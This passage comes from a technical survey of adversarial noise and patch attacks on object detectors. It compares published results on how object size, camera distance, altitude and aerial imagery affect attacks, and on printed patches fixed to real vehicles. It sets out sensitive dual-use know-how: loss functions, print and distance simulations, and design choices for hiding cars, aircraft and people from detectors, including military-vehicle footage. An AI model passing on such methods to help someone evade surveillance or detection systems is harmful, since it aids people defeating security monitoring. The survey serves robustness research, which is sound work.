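| RetinaNet (ResNet-101) | 28.0% | 12.9% | 35.0% | 21.6% |
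| FCOS (ResNet-50) | 20.8% | 11.1% | 30.6% | 30.1% |
| YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 20.8% | 22.4% | 23.6% | 28.4% |
| DETR | 28.0% | 17.5% | 33.2% | 26.9% |
| RTMDet-L | 17.1% | 5.4% | 23.3% | 8.3% |
| GLIP (Swin-L) | 13.0% | 3.2% | 16.1% | 4.3% |
| Grounding DINO (Swin-B) | 11.9% | 1.5% | 14.2% | 3.5% |

These falls are relative. The paper states that they are "10%-20% greater" for small objects in older detectors, meaning that the relative falls for small and large objects differ by 10 to 20 percentage points. For Faster R-CNN in the first row, the fall for small objects is about double that for large objects. With two substitutes, the fall for small objects is 8 to 15 points greater in every older detector except the Darknet version of YOLOv3, where the fall for large objects is slightly greater.

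The paper describes the gap between small and large objects as smaller, though still significant, in newer detectors (DETR, RTMDet, GLIP and Grounding DINO). With two substitutes, the gap is barely smaller, averaging 9.7 points over the 12 newer models and 10.1 over the 11 older ones. The ratio between the two falls is often much larger in newer models, because the attack barely affects large objects in the newest ones. Grounding DINO's fall is eight times as great for small objects as for large ones. Measured in mAP points, large objects could show the greater fall, since detectors score far lower on small COCO objects even without an attack.

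The gap between small and large objects also depends on how well the noise fits the detector. Adding FCOS to the substitute detectors nearly tripled its fall for large objects, raised its fall for small ones by half, and almost closed the gap. Weak noise may disrupt mainly small objects, while stronger noise disrupts large ones about as much. But a well-fitted attack doesn't always close the gap. Faster R-CNN with the ResNet-50 backbone was in both groups of substitutes and still had gaps of 10 and 8 points.

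Part of the damage doesn't depend on how the noise is designed. Random noise of the same maximum strength lowered Grounding DINO's overall score by 2.5%, compared with 4.1% for the attack made on two substitutes. For the first Faster R-CNN in the table, the figures were 5.3% and 15.1%. The paper doesn't split the random-noise result by object size, so some of the small-object gap, especially in the newer detectors, may come from sensitivity to any degraded image. EBAD aims to mislabel objects, so the table doesn't show how many small objects disappeared.

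### The same split under ordinary image damage

*Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) tested how sensitive detectors are to ordinary image damage, which is not optimised to fool them as an adversarial attack is. The paper used pixelation, simulated air turbulence and motion blur on six families of open-vocabulary detectors, which look for whatever a text prompt names. The measure was the score on damaged images divided by the score on clean ones.

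Pixelation at severity s shrinks each side of the image by a factor of 2ˢ and enlarges it again. At severity 3, an object 32 pixels wide keeps only as much detail as one 4 pixels wide, and an object 96 pixels wide as much as one 12 pixels wide. On COCO, pixelation harmed detection of large objects less than detection of small ones. Detectors were also robust on images with one object, but their robustness began to drop above three objects and levelled off at about ten. Overlap between objects made hardly any difference. Because crowded photographs tend to contain smaller objects and the team split the results by size and by number separately, the effect of number may partly be an effect of size.

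The detectors also appeared nearly twice as robust to pixelation on ODinW-13 as on COCO. ODinW-13 consists of 13 small image collections of subjects such as mushrooms, raccoons and aquarium animals. Only about 10% of its objects are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 42% in COCO, and about half of its images contain a single object, compared with 12% in COCO.

Pathak and colleagues attribute the difference to these large, isolated objects, but one of their own results complicates that explanation. LVIS relabels COCO's images with many more classes, and 58% of its objects are very small, yet detectors were about as robust on LVIS as on COCO. The team concludes that the images matter more than the labels. If so, the subjects and backgrounds in ODinW-13, as well as object size, may contribute to detectors' apparent robustness on it.

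### Near-invisible noise on distant vehicles

In *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf (2024) of the Dutch research organisation TNO varied camera distance instead of sorting objects by size. They used existing footage of nine military and civilian vehicles, each driving in a circle at ranges from 1,000 to 5,000 metres, and tested ranges up to 4,500 metres. Their perturbation, which they call a patch, is faint noise covering the whole frame, with a limit of 8/255. They made it with the vanishing version of TOG, in a white-box attack on a YOLOv3 detector trained on the same kind of footage.

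For the range test, the team made one pattern from daytime thermal video at 1,500 metres and added it unchanged to video from the other distances. The scores are mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5.

| Range | Clean mAP | Attacked mAP | Absolute fall | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 m | 86 | 9 | 77 points | 90% |
| 2,000 m | 81 | 5 | 76 points | 94% |
| 2,500 m | 69 | 15 | 54 points | 78% |
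| 3,000 m | 48 | 8 | 40 points | 84% |
| 3,500 m | 50 | 8 | 42 points | 84% |
| 4,000 m | 40 | 1 | 39 points | 99% |
| 4,500 m | 10 | 0 | 10 points | 100% |

The attack's relative effect was smallest at middle distances and largest at the far end of the range, where the detector was already failing without the attack. The abstract gives a median reduction of more than 95% for this test, but the median of the seven reductions is 90%.

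The attack's effect depended on the arrangement of the pattern's values. Shuffling them cut the average effect to 16%, and random noise with the same limit had almost no effect.

This success is partly explained by the training, in which the team randomly resized the frames to between 75% and 150% while making the noise. If a vehicle's apparent size shrinks in proportion to its range, this gave the 1,500-metre footage the vehicle sizes found at about 1,000 to 2,000 metres. Only the tests from 2,500 metres outwards therefore used unfamiliar sizes. At 2,500 to 3,500 metres, the relative fall was about ten points smaller than at the nearer ranges, but the attack was still very effective.

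Van Lier and colleagues' attack weakened far more when the type of footage changed than when objects were smaller or farther away. Noise made from two vehicle types in daytime thermal video lowered mAP by 97% on the other vehicles filmed the same way, but by only 39% on thermal video shot at night and 29% on visible-light video. The researchers trained a separate detector for each type of footage, so the change of detector probably also weakened the attack.

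### Roof patches at three altitudes

Patches behave differently in EVD4UAV, the drone collection by Sun and colleagues with vehicles filmed from 50, 70 and 90 metres. The team pasted patches digitally onto every roof, 50 pixels wide at the lowest altitude, 40 at the middle one and 30 at the highest. They compared three kinds of attack:

- The white-box attack makes a separate patch for each detector. It lowers the scores of proposed regions in Faster R-CNN and raises the classification loss in DETR and YOLOv8.
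- One black-box attack uses CLIP, a model that matches images to text, and alters the patch until cropped vehicles match "boat" better than "vehicle".
- The other black-box attack pushes the features that an image classifier extracts from patched vehicles away from those of clean ones.

Each cell gives mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for 50, 70 and 90 metres, in that order.

| Patch | Faster R-CNN | DETR | YOLOv8 |
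|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.0 / 94.7 / 95.7 | 95.2 / 93.1 / 91.5 | 98.2 / 98.9 / 99.1 |
| Plain cover | 91.2 / 91.3 / 90.4 | 94.4 / 92.3 / 91.0 | 97.0 / 98.1 / 98.8 |
| Random noise | 93.0 / 93.7 / 93.7 | 93.8 / 91.7 / 90.1 | 95.3 / 95.8 / 98.0 |
| White-box, made on Faster R-CNN | 17.5 / 29.0 / 51.1 | 88.7 / 85.4 / 86.6 | 95.6 / 94.2 / 97.6 |
| White-box, made on DETR | 73.7 / 85.6 / 86.4 | 50.7 / 73.9 / 87.5 | 91.7 / 88.4 / 97.1 |
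| White-box, made on YOLOv8 | 51.1 / 68.5 / 92.4 | 31.3 / 53.9 / 86.2 | 33.7 / 10.0 / 74.5 |
| Black-box, CLIP | 93.0 / 91.4 / 91.6 | 91.1 / 81.1 / 88.2 | 94.0 / 83.0 / 97.2 |
| Black-box, features | 92.9 / 94.6 / 94.7 | 91.1 / 93.5 / 89.7 | 95.4 / 96.4 / 98.0 |

Every white-box patch did less damage to its own detector at 90 metres than at 50. The decline was steady for Faster R-CNN and DETR, but the YOLOv8 patch worked best on YOLOv8 at 70 metres. At all three altitudes, the YOLOv8 patch was also more effective against DETR than DETR's own patch. The black-box patches did little more damage than a plain cover, except for the CLIP patch against DETR and YOLOv8 at 70 metres.

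Poor detection of distant cars can't explain the pattern, because scores on unattacked images hardly change with altitude. The number of training examples doesn't explain it either. The team trained each patch on all altitudes together, and more than 50,000 of the 90,886 labelled vehicles come from images taken at 90 metres, the highest altitude, which should have favoured that altitude.

### Patch pixels and share of the car

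A patch on a car that appears smaller might fail because it covers less of the car or because it has fewer pixels. Sun and colleagues also pasted the YOLOv8 patch at smaller sizes, and their results help to separate these explanations. A car seen by the same camera from 90 metres should be 50/90 as wide in pixels as from 50 metres. Multiplying the patch width by altitude ÷ 50 therefore gives its width relative to the car, on the scale of the 50-metre images. The table adds this figure to the published scores.

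| Patch width (pixels) | Altitude | Width on the 50 m scale | Faster R-CNN | DETR | YOLOv8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 m | 50 | 51.1 | 31.3 | 33.7 |
| 40 | 50 m | 40 | 84.9 | 93.5 | 34.7 |
| 40 | 70 m | 56 | 68.5 | 53.9 | 10.0 |
| 30 | 50 m | 30 | 94.1 | 94.5 | 84.2 |
| 30 | 70 m | 42 | 94.3 | 91.3 | 39.9 |
| 30 | 90 m | 54 | 92.4 | 86.2 | 74.5 |
| 20 | 70 m | 28 | 94.7 | 92.9 | 99.0 |
| 20 | 90 m | 36 | 94.8 | 89.7 | 98.6 |
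| 10 | 90 m | 18 | 92.8 | 91.3 | 98.4 |

The standard patches of 50, 40 and 30 pixels cover a similar share of the car at their respective altitudes, and the two smaller ones cover slightly more than the largest. The attack on Faster R-CNN and DETR still weakens with each reduction in pixel size, so coverage can't be the cause.

With the pixel width held fixed, by contrast, a 40-pixel patch did more damage at 70 metres than at 50 against all three detectors, because it covered more of each car. A 30-pixel patch became gradually more effective against DETR as the cars became smaller in the image. The exception was YOLOv8, against which the 30-pixel patch was much more effective at 70 metres than at 90.

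Small cars in these images are therefore not generally harder to hide, but a patch scaled down to fit one has fewer pixels and loses much of its pattern. Patches smaller than about 30 pixels had almost no effect, even when they covered as large a share of the car as some larger patches that worked. However, these were all shrunken copies of one pattern, and a pattern optimised for 20 pixels from the start might work better.

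### Printed patches at ground level

Printed patches photographed at ground level usually weaken with distance too. *DOEPatch* (2023) reports that patches succeeded less often at 5 to 7 metres than at 2 to 4, and that every patch tested failed completely at 8 to 10. In *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023), the success rate per video frame against a vehicle detector fell from 96.5% at 1 metre to 83.5% at 5. *FCA* (2021), which covers an entire simulated car in camouflage, reports that success drops sharply at longer camera distances when something partly hides the car. The paper suggests this happens because the car becomes too small in the image and the obstacle then hides too much of the camouflage.

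Attacks do not always weaken with distance. In *MVPatch* (2023), two patches worked best at 1 metre and two others at 2 metres. *SABER* (2025) places an adversarial 3D object in driving scenes. Its success rate stayed high from near to far against a detector that uses car-mounted cameras to locate vehicles on an overhead map.

*AdvSerial* (2026), by contrast, reports that its attack made pedestrian detectors fail more often as a person walked away from the camera, from 5 to 30 metres. Without the attack, the detectors remained stable over their working range in good light, so ordinary misses don't explain the trend.

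Distance in metres is a poor way to compare these results, because a longer lens or a larger print gives the patch more pixels at the same distance. Each attack's outcome may depend on whether the patch's pattern or the person's outline becomes unrecognisable first as distance increases.

### Why small objects and small patches can both be weak

The results for noise and patches are compatible because the two perturbations scale differently with object size. Noise with a limit of 8/255 can change every pixel of a car 20 pixels wide, and all the background around it, as strongly as it can change a car 200 pixels wide. A square patch half as wide as the car covers 10,000 pixels on the larger car but only 100 on the smaller one. The smaller car gives the detector less information, but the patch also has fewer pixels with which to mislead the detector.

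*AdvSerial* proposes the first half of this explanation, that distant people cover fewer pixels and produce weaker features relative to noise. Pixelation tests by Pathak and colleagues support it, since removing detail from an image reduced detection of small objects most. These tests involved no attack, so they show that detectors can lose little detail before missing small objects, but not how an attack exploits that.

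Small objects may also start with confidence scores closer to the reporting threshold, so that a slight drop removes them. None of these studies tests this directly by comparing small and large objects that had the same confidence before the attack. The explanation also fits the success rates better than the COCO results, since mAP does not use a single confidence threshold.

Another possible factor is the stride of the detector's feature maps, which is the spacing of the grids on which it makes predictions. YOLOv3's grid cells are 8 pixels wide on its finest grid and 32 on its coarsest. A 20-pixel car spans two or three cells on the finest grid, so an attacker has fewer candidate boxes to suppress than with a larger car. But a 10-pixel patch on that car spans little more than one cell, which leaves almost no room for a pattern. Stride could therefore make small objects easier to attack with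 noise and harder to attack with patches, although no study here varied it while keeping the rest of the detector fixed.

Loss of patch detail has the most direct evidence, from the altitude and patch-size results above. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, argue that attackers make the problem worse by simulating distance badly. Most simply shrink the patch while optimising it. A real camera also blurs it, sharpening and contrast filters alter it, and haze shifts its colours towards the sky's:

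I_d = I · e^(−βd) + S · (1 − e^(−βd)),

where I is the object's image close up, S the colour of the sky, d the distance and β the rate at which the air scatters light.

Cheng and colleagues fitted a simulation of these effects, with only 15 adjustable numbers, to photographs of printed images taken at different distances. When they optimised patches through the simulation, the coarse shapes that worked far away differed from those that worked close up. Only coarse shapes survive at long range, so they optimised mainly for long distances first, then added fine texture for short distances while penalising changes to the coarse shapes. In physical trials, the resulting patterns worked at varying distances against YOLOv5, Deformable DETR and Mask R-CNN. Beyond about 41 metres, none of the detectors they tested could find pedestrians reliably even without an attack.

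## Digital attacks on drone and satellite images

Several teams have attacked detectors using only images taken from above, pasting the perturbation in digitally. Three report success rates of about 80%, similar to many ground-level results. But the teams differed in which objects they kept, how much of each object they covered and what they counted as a success, so similar rates can come from very different attacks.

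### A patch trained for drone cameras

Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023), in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, trained patches to hide cars, trucks, buses and people in VisDrone images. They attacked a small and a large version of YOLOv5, each trained on VisDrone twice, once from scratch and once starting from a model already trained on COCO.

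While optimising a patch, they imitated what happens when someone prints it and a drone films it:

- **Printing.** They multiplied the patch's colours by a random factor of about 0.5 and added a tiny random offset.
- **Brightness.** They varied the contrast by up to 20%, shifted the brightness by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and added noise of up to 0.1.
- **Angle.** They rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees. This turns the patch within the image but doesn't flatten it, as a view from the side would.
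- **Distance.** They resized the patch to 30% of each object's box, so distant objects received patches with fewer pixels.

They then adjusted the patch to reduce

L = 2.5 L_tv + 1.2 L_sal + L_conf.

L_conf is the detector's class confidence multiplied by its objectness score, averaged over the attacked objects. L_tv penalises abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels, which a camera may not capture, and L_sal penalises vivid colours, which people would notice.

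The team measured success as the share of objects detected in the clean image that the detector no longer found with the patch. For the small YOLOv5 that started from COCO weights, the patch hid 78.1% of detected cars when it covered 30% of the box and 41% when it covered 20%.

The table gives average precision at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for the same detector. The last column is calculated from the published scores.

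| Class | No patch | Random patch | Trained patch | Share of the fall that a random patch also causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0.87 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 28% |
| Truck | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 74% |
| Bus | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 71% |
| People | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 23% |
| All four | 0.66 | 0.40 | 0.11 | 47% |

For trucks and buses, most of the damage comes from covering the vehicle, while the pattern matters much more for cars and people. The score for people falls by 96%, compared with 69% for cars, even though people are among the smallest objects in these images. In the altitude results in EVD4UAV, by contrast, patches with few pixels did little damage. The difference may be because Shrestha and colleagues optimised their pattern at the small sizes it would have in the images.

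Their images contained fewer tiny objects than VisDrone normally does, because they removed every object covering less than 0.05% of the image to leave enough room for a patch. In a full-size image of 2000 by 1500 pixels, that cut-off is 1,500 pixels, or a square about 39 pixels wide, so it would remove every object smaller than 32 by 32. The remaining task is also easier for the detector. The small YOLOv5 scored 66% on the four remaining classes, while the best entry in VisDrone's 2020 contest scored 58% on all ten at the same IoU threshold.

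The team also tried the car patch on the other three detectors without changing it:

| Detector under attack | Detected cars hidden |
|---|---|
| Small, started from COCO (used to make the patch) | 78.1% |
| Small, trained from scratch | 75.7% |
| Large, trained from scratch | 69.0% |
| Large, started from COCO | 79.0% |

The abstract gives these transfer results as up to 75% for a different initialisation and 78% for a different architecture. It also gives a success rate of up to 80% with full access to the detector, which is closer to the average relative fall in mAP than to the 78.1% of cars hidden. Shrestha and colleagues attribute the good transfer to the similar designs of the two YOLOv5 models. All four detectors were trained on the same VisDrone images, so the experiment tests transfer between detectors but not between datasets.

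### Adding weather, blur and shadows

In *URAdv*, Xi, Ru and colleagues (2025) used the same two sizes of YOLOv5 and a similar loss, but trained their patch on deliberately degraded images. In their dataset, VisDrone-13, 10% of the images are clean and the rest have simulated weather, camera blur or sensor noise. During training, they also put random light spots and shadows on the patch. To cope with changes in altitude, they nested smaller patches inside larger ones and re-optimised the result after each nesting.

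The patch succeeded against 82.0% of objects, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points over five runs, compared with 32.3% for a random patch. Unlike Shrestha and colleagues, the team counted wrong labels as successes, in addition to missed objects. The 82.0% was the highest success rate in their tests of different light and shadow settings. The rate fell to 78.5% in stronger light and to 75.5% with the most transparent shadows.

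The introduction reports a relatively high success rate on "other datasets of the same type". However, the results section gives figures only for VisDrone-13, so how much the success rate drops on other datasets is unknown. The paper's 78.5% figure is for transfer between detector models. A proper comparison of datasets would also be slow if it required a new patch for each one, since training this patch took about 200 hours on a single graphics card.

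### Twenty detectors trained on DOTA

Mei, Lian and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Study on the Robustness of Image Classification and Object Detection*, compared many more detectors. They trained 20 on DOTA images, cut into squares of 1,024 pixels, and made the patches using RSOD, another aerial collection, whose classes include aircraft and oil tanks. They made no matching patches from DOTA images, so the results don't show how much the change of collection weakened the attack.

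The team first tested the detectors with seven kinds of ordinary image damage at five strengths. Random noise and salt-and-pepper noise lowered mAP most, while rain, snow and fog lowered it less. YOLOv5 and YOLOv3 were the most robust, followed by the Swin Transformer, the only transformer-based model tested.

The researchers then tested four patch attacks, two with the patch on the object and two with it outside. They used each detector's output on clean images as the ground truth, so that objects it had already missed didn't count as successful attacks. In the digital tests, the four attacks generally had similar effects. The Swin Transformer was the most resistant detector overall, and the YOLOv5 models were also fairly resistant. YOLOv2 was the easiest to attack, even with patches made using other detectors, and Faster R-CNN and SSD were also relatively vulnerable.

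SSD was among the five best detectors under fog and salt-and-pepper noise but among the easier ones to fool with a patch, so resistance to ordinary image damage did not guarantee resistance to patches. The benchmark tested adversarial noise only on classifiers of aerial scenes, not on detectors. This noise transferred poorly between convolutional networks and transformers in either direction.

### Coloured squares on aircraft

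In *ColorFD*, Guo, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a black-box attack to hide aircraft with four small solid-colour squares per aircraft. Their test set was 100 DIOR images containing 407 aircraft that ranged from about 30 by 30 to 300 by 300 pixels.

Like EvoAttack, it improves a population of candidates over many generations. Each candidate specifies the positions and colours of all the squares in an image. For each aircraft t, the algorithm finds the highest score s_j among boxes that have the right label and overlap the aircraft sufficiently, then adds these up:

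F = Σ_t max_j s_j.

A lower total is better, but a new candidate that raises the total by exposing one aircraft may still hide another better. If the new candidate is worse overall, the algorithm therefore tries copying its squares into the old candidate one aircraft at a time, and keeps each change only if the total does not rise. This should help in images with many objects.

The team also tried a guided version. It slides coloured squares over each aircraft, measures how much the detector's confidence drops at each position, and limits the search to the most sensitive areas.

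The table shows the share of aircraft hidden. AP-PA and BADEI are white-box attacks, and Bbox-Att is black-box.

| Attack | YOLOv3u | YOLOv5u | Faster R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 4.7% | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Random noise | 7.1% | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| Bbox-Att | 43.5% | 42.5% | 49.6% |
| AP-PA | 69.5% | 59.0% | 89.4% |
| BADEI | 77.2% | 77.6% | 94.8% |
| ColorFD, unguided | 71.5% | 70.8% | 95.1% |
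| ColorFD, guided | 78.9% | 79.6% | 88.2% |

The first row shows that aircraft missed without an attack count as successes. Excluding them would lower the guided attack's rate on YOLOv5u only from 79.6% to 79.3%, assuming that the attack did not cause the detector to find any of them.

The choice of detector matters far more. Every attack hid more aircraft from Faster R-CNN than from either YOLO model, which agrees with the benchmark by Mei and colleagues. The guided search helped against the YOLO models but not against Faster R-CNN. An alternative that needs less computation searched areas that were sensitive across many similar aircraft, and it hid 99.4% of twin-engine jets from Faster R-CNN.

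Each square had a size ratio of 0.15 to the aircraft's box. If this refers to width, a square would be about 5 pixels wide on the smallest aircraft and 45 on the largest, and the four would cover 9% of the box. A solid colour has no fine pattern to lose when it shrinks, so this attack may work better on small objects than a detailed patch does, but this is a guess because the paper doesn't split the success rate by aircraft size. Some samples needed several optimisation attempts, so an attacker with only one attempt might succeed less often.

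Results for AP-PA also vary within aerial data. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022), which introduced AP-PA, reports that it cut average precision by up to 87.9% in white-box tests and 85.5% in black-box tests. When Guo and colleagues re-ran it on DIOR, the relative fall was 68% for YOLOv5u, 82% for YOLOv3u and 91% for Faster R-CNN. The original maximum therefore poorly predicts the fall for any one detector.

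### The same attack on two aerial scenes

In *ARMOR*, Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) mainly aimed to protect detectors when few labelled images are available, but they also tested one attack on two aerial scenes. The first is a side street filmed by a fixed overhead camera (843 images), and the second is a crowded car park filmed from a moving drone (541 images).

The attacker puts one patch on each car's roof. A transfer patch targets a YOLOv3 detector trained on COWC, the aerial car collection, without any images from the scene. A defence-aware patch targets the detector in use. The table gives the detector's average confidence over all labelled cars. A lower value means a stronger attack.

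| Scene | Detector | No patch | Transfer patch | Defence-aware patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side street | COWC only | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Side street | trained further on the scene | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| Side street | ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Car park | COWC only | 0.78 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Car park | trained further on the scene | 0.94 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Car park | ARMOR | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.71 |

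Both scenes show cars from above, but which one is easier to attack depends on the detector. Under attack, the COWC detector's confidence is lower in the car park than on the side street. After further training on each scene, the detector is more vulnerable on the side street.

In the side-street tests, the detector was still vulnerable after retraining. Further training on 780 local images raised its confidence on clean images to 0.96, but the patch made for the earlier detector still lowered it to 0.36.

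ARMOR continues training from this point with everything outside the labelled boxes blacked out and random patches placed on the cars, so the detector has to recognise a partly covered car without relying on its surroundings. A final stage mixes the original images back in, because training only on blacked-out images caused many false detections. ARMOR's side-street results were weaker against other versions of the attack. The strongest version, which started from a random pattern, lowered the average confidence to 0.48, just below the usual reporting threshold of 0.5.

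Average confidence doesn't show how often an attack succeeds. An average of 0.43 could mean that every car scored slightly below 0.5, or that some scored near 1 and others near 0. Average precision can be even more misleading, because it doesn't depend on how high the scores are. On the side street, the defence-aware patch lowered the further-trained detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.14, while average precision fell only from 1.00 to 0.95.

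### Transformer and open-vocabulary detectors

Recent aerial attacks still often target YOLO models. *The Vanishing Truth Patch* (2026), for example, reports a high success rate for a patch that adapts to object size, in tests on the aircraft dataset MAR20 with YOLOv3 and two sizes of YOLOv5. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) describes attacks on overhead detection systems as relatively underexplored.

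Results for transformers are mixed. The Swin Transformer was the most resistant detector in the DOTA benchmark, but the camouflage attack by Fang and colleagues did more damage to the transformer-based ViTDet than to Faster R-CNN on aerial crops. Transformer designs vary widely, and the attacks also differed. None of these aerial experiments includes an open-vocabulary detector such as Grounding DINO. That model lost little of its score to noise on COCO, but this does not show whether it would resist a patch on aerial images.

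### The studies side by side

The table lists the main aerial results alongside two ground-level ones. For each study that tested several detectors, it gives one result, from an experiment reasonably similar in design to one in another row.

| Study | Images | Object size | Detector | Budget | Success measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shrestha and colleagues | VisDrone, cars | at least 0.05% of the image | YOLOv5 Small | patch on 30% of the box | detected cars lost | 78.1% |
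| Xi and colleagues | VisDrone-13 | small to large | YOLOv5 Small | 64 × 64 patch, resized | objects missed or mislabelled | 82.0% |
| Mei and colleagues | DOTA and RSOD | varied | 20 detectors | patches on or outside objects | average precision, with clean output as 100% | Swin most resistant, YOLOv2 least |
| Guo and colleagues | DIOR, aircraft | 30–300 pixels wide | YOLOv5u | four squares, ratio 0.15 each | aircraft without a correct box | 79.6% |
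| Wang, Lau and colleagues | drone images of a car park | cars, size not stated | YOLOv3, trained further on the scene | one roof patch | average confidence | 0.94 → 0.43 |
| Fang and colleagues, aerial | LINZ crops | cars about 183 × 73 pixels after enlargement | Faster R-CNN | whole vehicle repainted | relative fall in average precision | 77% |
| Fang and colleagues, ground | COCO, vehicles | varied | Faster R-CNN | whole vehicle repainted | relative fall in average precision | 82% |
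| McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues, ground | COCO and KITTI | varied | Faster R-CNN and DETR | noise inside the boxes | images with no object above 0.9 confidence | all runs succeeded |

The difference between two rows does not isolate the effect of aerial images. The first two rows differ by four points, but a mislabelled car counts as a success in one and not in the other. In one study, enlarging the patch from 20% to 30% of the box raised the rate by 37 points. Switching detectors changed unguided ColorFD's rate by 24 points on the same aircraft. Both differences are larger than any gap between the three rates near 80%.

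Those three rates also include different amounts of damage from simply covering the object. A random patch succeeded against 32.3% of objects in the experiment by Xi and colleagues, while random noise left only 3.0% of aircraft undetected by YOLOv5u in the ColorFD experiment. The trained attacks therefore exceeded their controls by about 50 and 77 percentage points, respectively, although their overall success rates are nearly the same.

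The same problem arises with ground-level patches. In the VOC test by Wu and colleagues, a plain grey patch caused 61% of the fall in average precision for people, compared with 23% for the random patch on VisDrone. The two tests used different detectors and patches of different size and content, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that the trained pattern contributes more in drone images.

One also cannot convert these per-object rates into per-image rates without knowing how the surviving objects were spread across the images. *Threatening Patch Attacks on Object Detection* (2023) describes the objects in DIOR and DOTA as "globally sparse and locally dense", so even the average number of objects per image is a poor guide to how closely they cluster.

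### The closest pairs

The two rows from Fang and colleagues are the closest to a fair comparison between ground-level and aerial images, because one team ran the same attack with the same detector designs and success measure. But the aerial images were enlarged crops, so they provide little evidence about small objects or crowding.

The VisDrone experiments by Shrestha and colleagues and by Xi and colleagues are the most similar pair from separate teams. Both used YOLOv5 with an input of 640 by 640 pixels and trained patches to lower the product of confidence and objectness. Isolating the effect of the degraded images would require testing both patches on the same objects, at the same size, with the same definition of success. Even that test would only compare conditions within drone footage and would not measure the difference between drone footage and street scenes.

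ARMOR's two scenes are better matched because both use the same attack, COWC detector and measure. Both show cars from above, but they differ in crowding and camera movement. The order of the two scenes reversed after further training, so they are useful mainly as a warning about comparing ground and aerial images.

ColorFD and EvoAttack are hard to compare directly. Both search for a vanishing attack using only the detector's output, but ColorFD places a few coloured squares while EvoAttack changes scattered pixels, and EvoAttack's published abstract gives no success rate for aerial images. Running ColorFD on cars in COCO or KITTI would be more informative, especially alongside a matching test on VisDrone cars of the same size in pixels. If the success rates still differed, object size would no longer be the obvious explanation.

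## Printed patches photographed from the air

In the digital tests, software pasted each patch into a finished photograph. To hide a real car from a drone, an attacker has to print the patch and fix it in place before the drone passes overhead. The printer may not reproduce the patch's colours accurately, and sun and dust change them further. From high up, the camera may record only a few pixels of the pattern.

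Two teams have tested printed patches with full-size vehicles and reached opposite conclusions. One found no video frame in which a patch worked. The other lowered a detector's confidence in every car it tested, in some cases by 80%.

### A Jeep in the Californian desert

*Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, by Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, used drone footage of a Jeep Wrangler driving around a desert property in Kern County, California. The drone shot 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (122 metres), and took some footage while climbing, descending or swooping towards the Jeep.

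The team attacked four versions of Faster R-CNN. One was trained only on COCO. The other three were trained further on xView's satellite images, on COWC's images taken from aircraft, or on OATML, a set of low-altitude drone photographs of a military vehicle in the Californian desert. The team didn't tune any of them to the test site because it expected that many real users would also rely on lightly adapted models.

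The patches came from an attack that Lee and Kolter (2019), in *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection*, designed to hide objects that the patch does not touch. It searches for the patch δ that raises the detector's training loss J the most, averaged over images x and random transformations t:

δ* = arg max E[J(h(A(δ, x, t)), y)].

Here A pastes the transformed patch into the image, h is the detector and y contains the correct boxes and labels. After each step, the algorithm clips the patch's values to between 0 and 1, the valid range for pixel values. The detector usually also draws many false boxes on such a patch.

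Hartnett and colleagues made a small patch (160 by 160 pixels) and a large one (320 by 320) for each detector. The table gives the digital results as mAP out of 100, averaged over ten IoU thresholds.

| Detector's further training | No patch | Small, random | Small, trained | Large, random | Large, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (COCO only) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| xView | 5 | 4 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
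| COWC | 45 | 40 | 19 | 27 | 0 |
| OATML | 71 | 71 | 14 | 71 | 2 |

Only the last two rows are good evidence that the patches worked digitally. The COCO detector found almost nothing in the overhead test images even without a patch. The xView detector scored only 5, compared with about 22 for the baseline released with the xView competition.

Even for OATML, the vehicle disappeared less often than the fall in mAP suggests. With the large trained patch, average recall fell only from 77% to 73%. The detector still put a box on the vehicle, perhaps with less confidence, but it also reported many objects that weren't there. On COWC, the large trained patch did hide vehicles, cutting recall to 1%, compared with 38% for a random patch of the same size.

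The team printed two patches on 4-foot (1.2-metre) squares of matte paper, and others on smaller sheets of paper and fabric. They fixed patches to the Jeep, laid others on the ground along its route and ran all four detectors on the footage. In the frames they show, no false boxes appeared on the patch, and the xView detector still detected the Jeep, labelling it a "haul truck" or a "truck".

Several checks narrowed down the cause of the failure. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches produced false boxes, and a photograph of a blank white wall did not, so printing had not destroyed the pattern. A patch pasted digitally into a desert image also worked, so the scenery did not cause the failure. But in a phone photograph of the Jeep with several patches attached, the patches produced no false boxes. The attack therefore failed even at ground level, where the drone's height was not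 a factor.

Hartnett and colleagues suspect a mismatch of scale. Each pixel in xView covers 0.3 metres of ground, so a patch 160 pixels wide corresponds to a square 48 metres wide, about 40 times the width of the printed patch. In one digital example, shrinking either the patch or the image to 89.5% of its size removed the patch's effect.

The 1.2-metre patch would also have been only about 11 pixels wide in a 1,920-pixel video frame when filmed from 122 metres, assuming a typical wide drone lens with a horizontal view of 84 degrees. The team trained one patch with random resizing, between half and twice its normal size, and saw no noticeable improvement. But that range covers widths of 80 to 320 pixels, so the training would not have prepared the patch to work at a width of 11 pixels.

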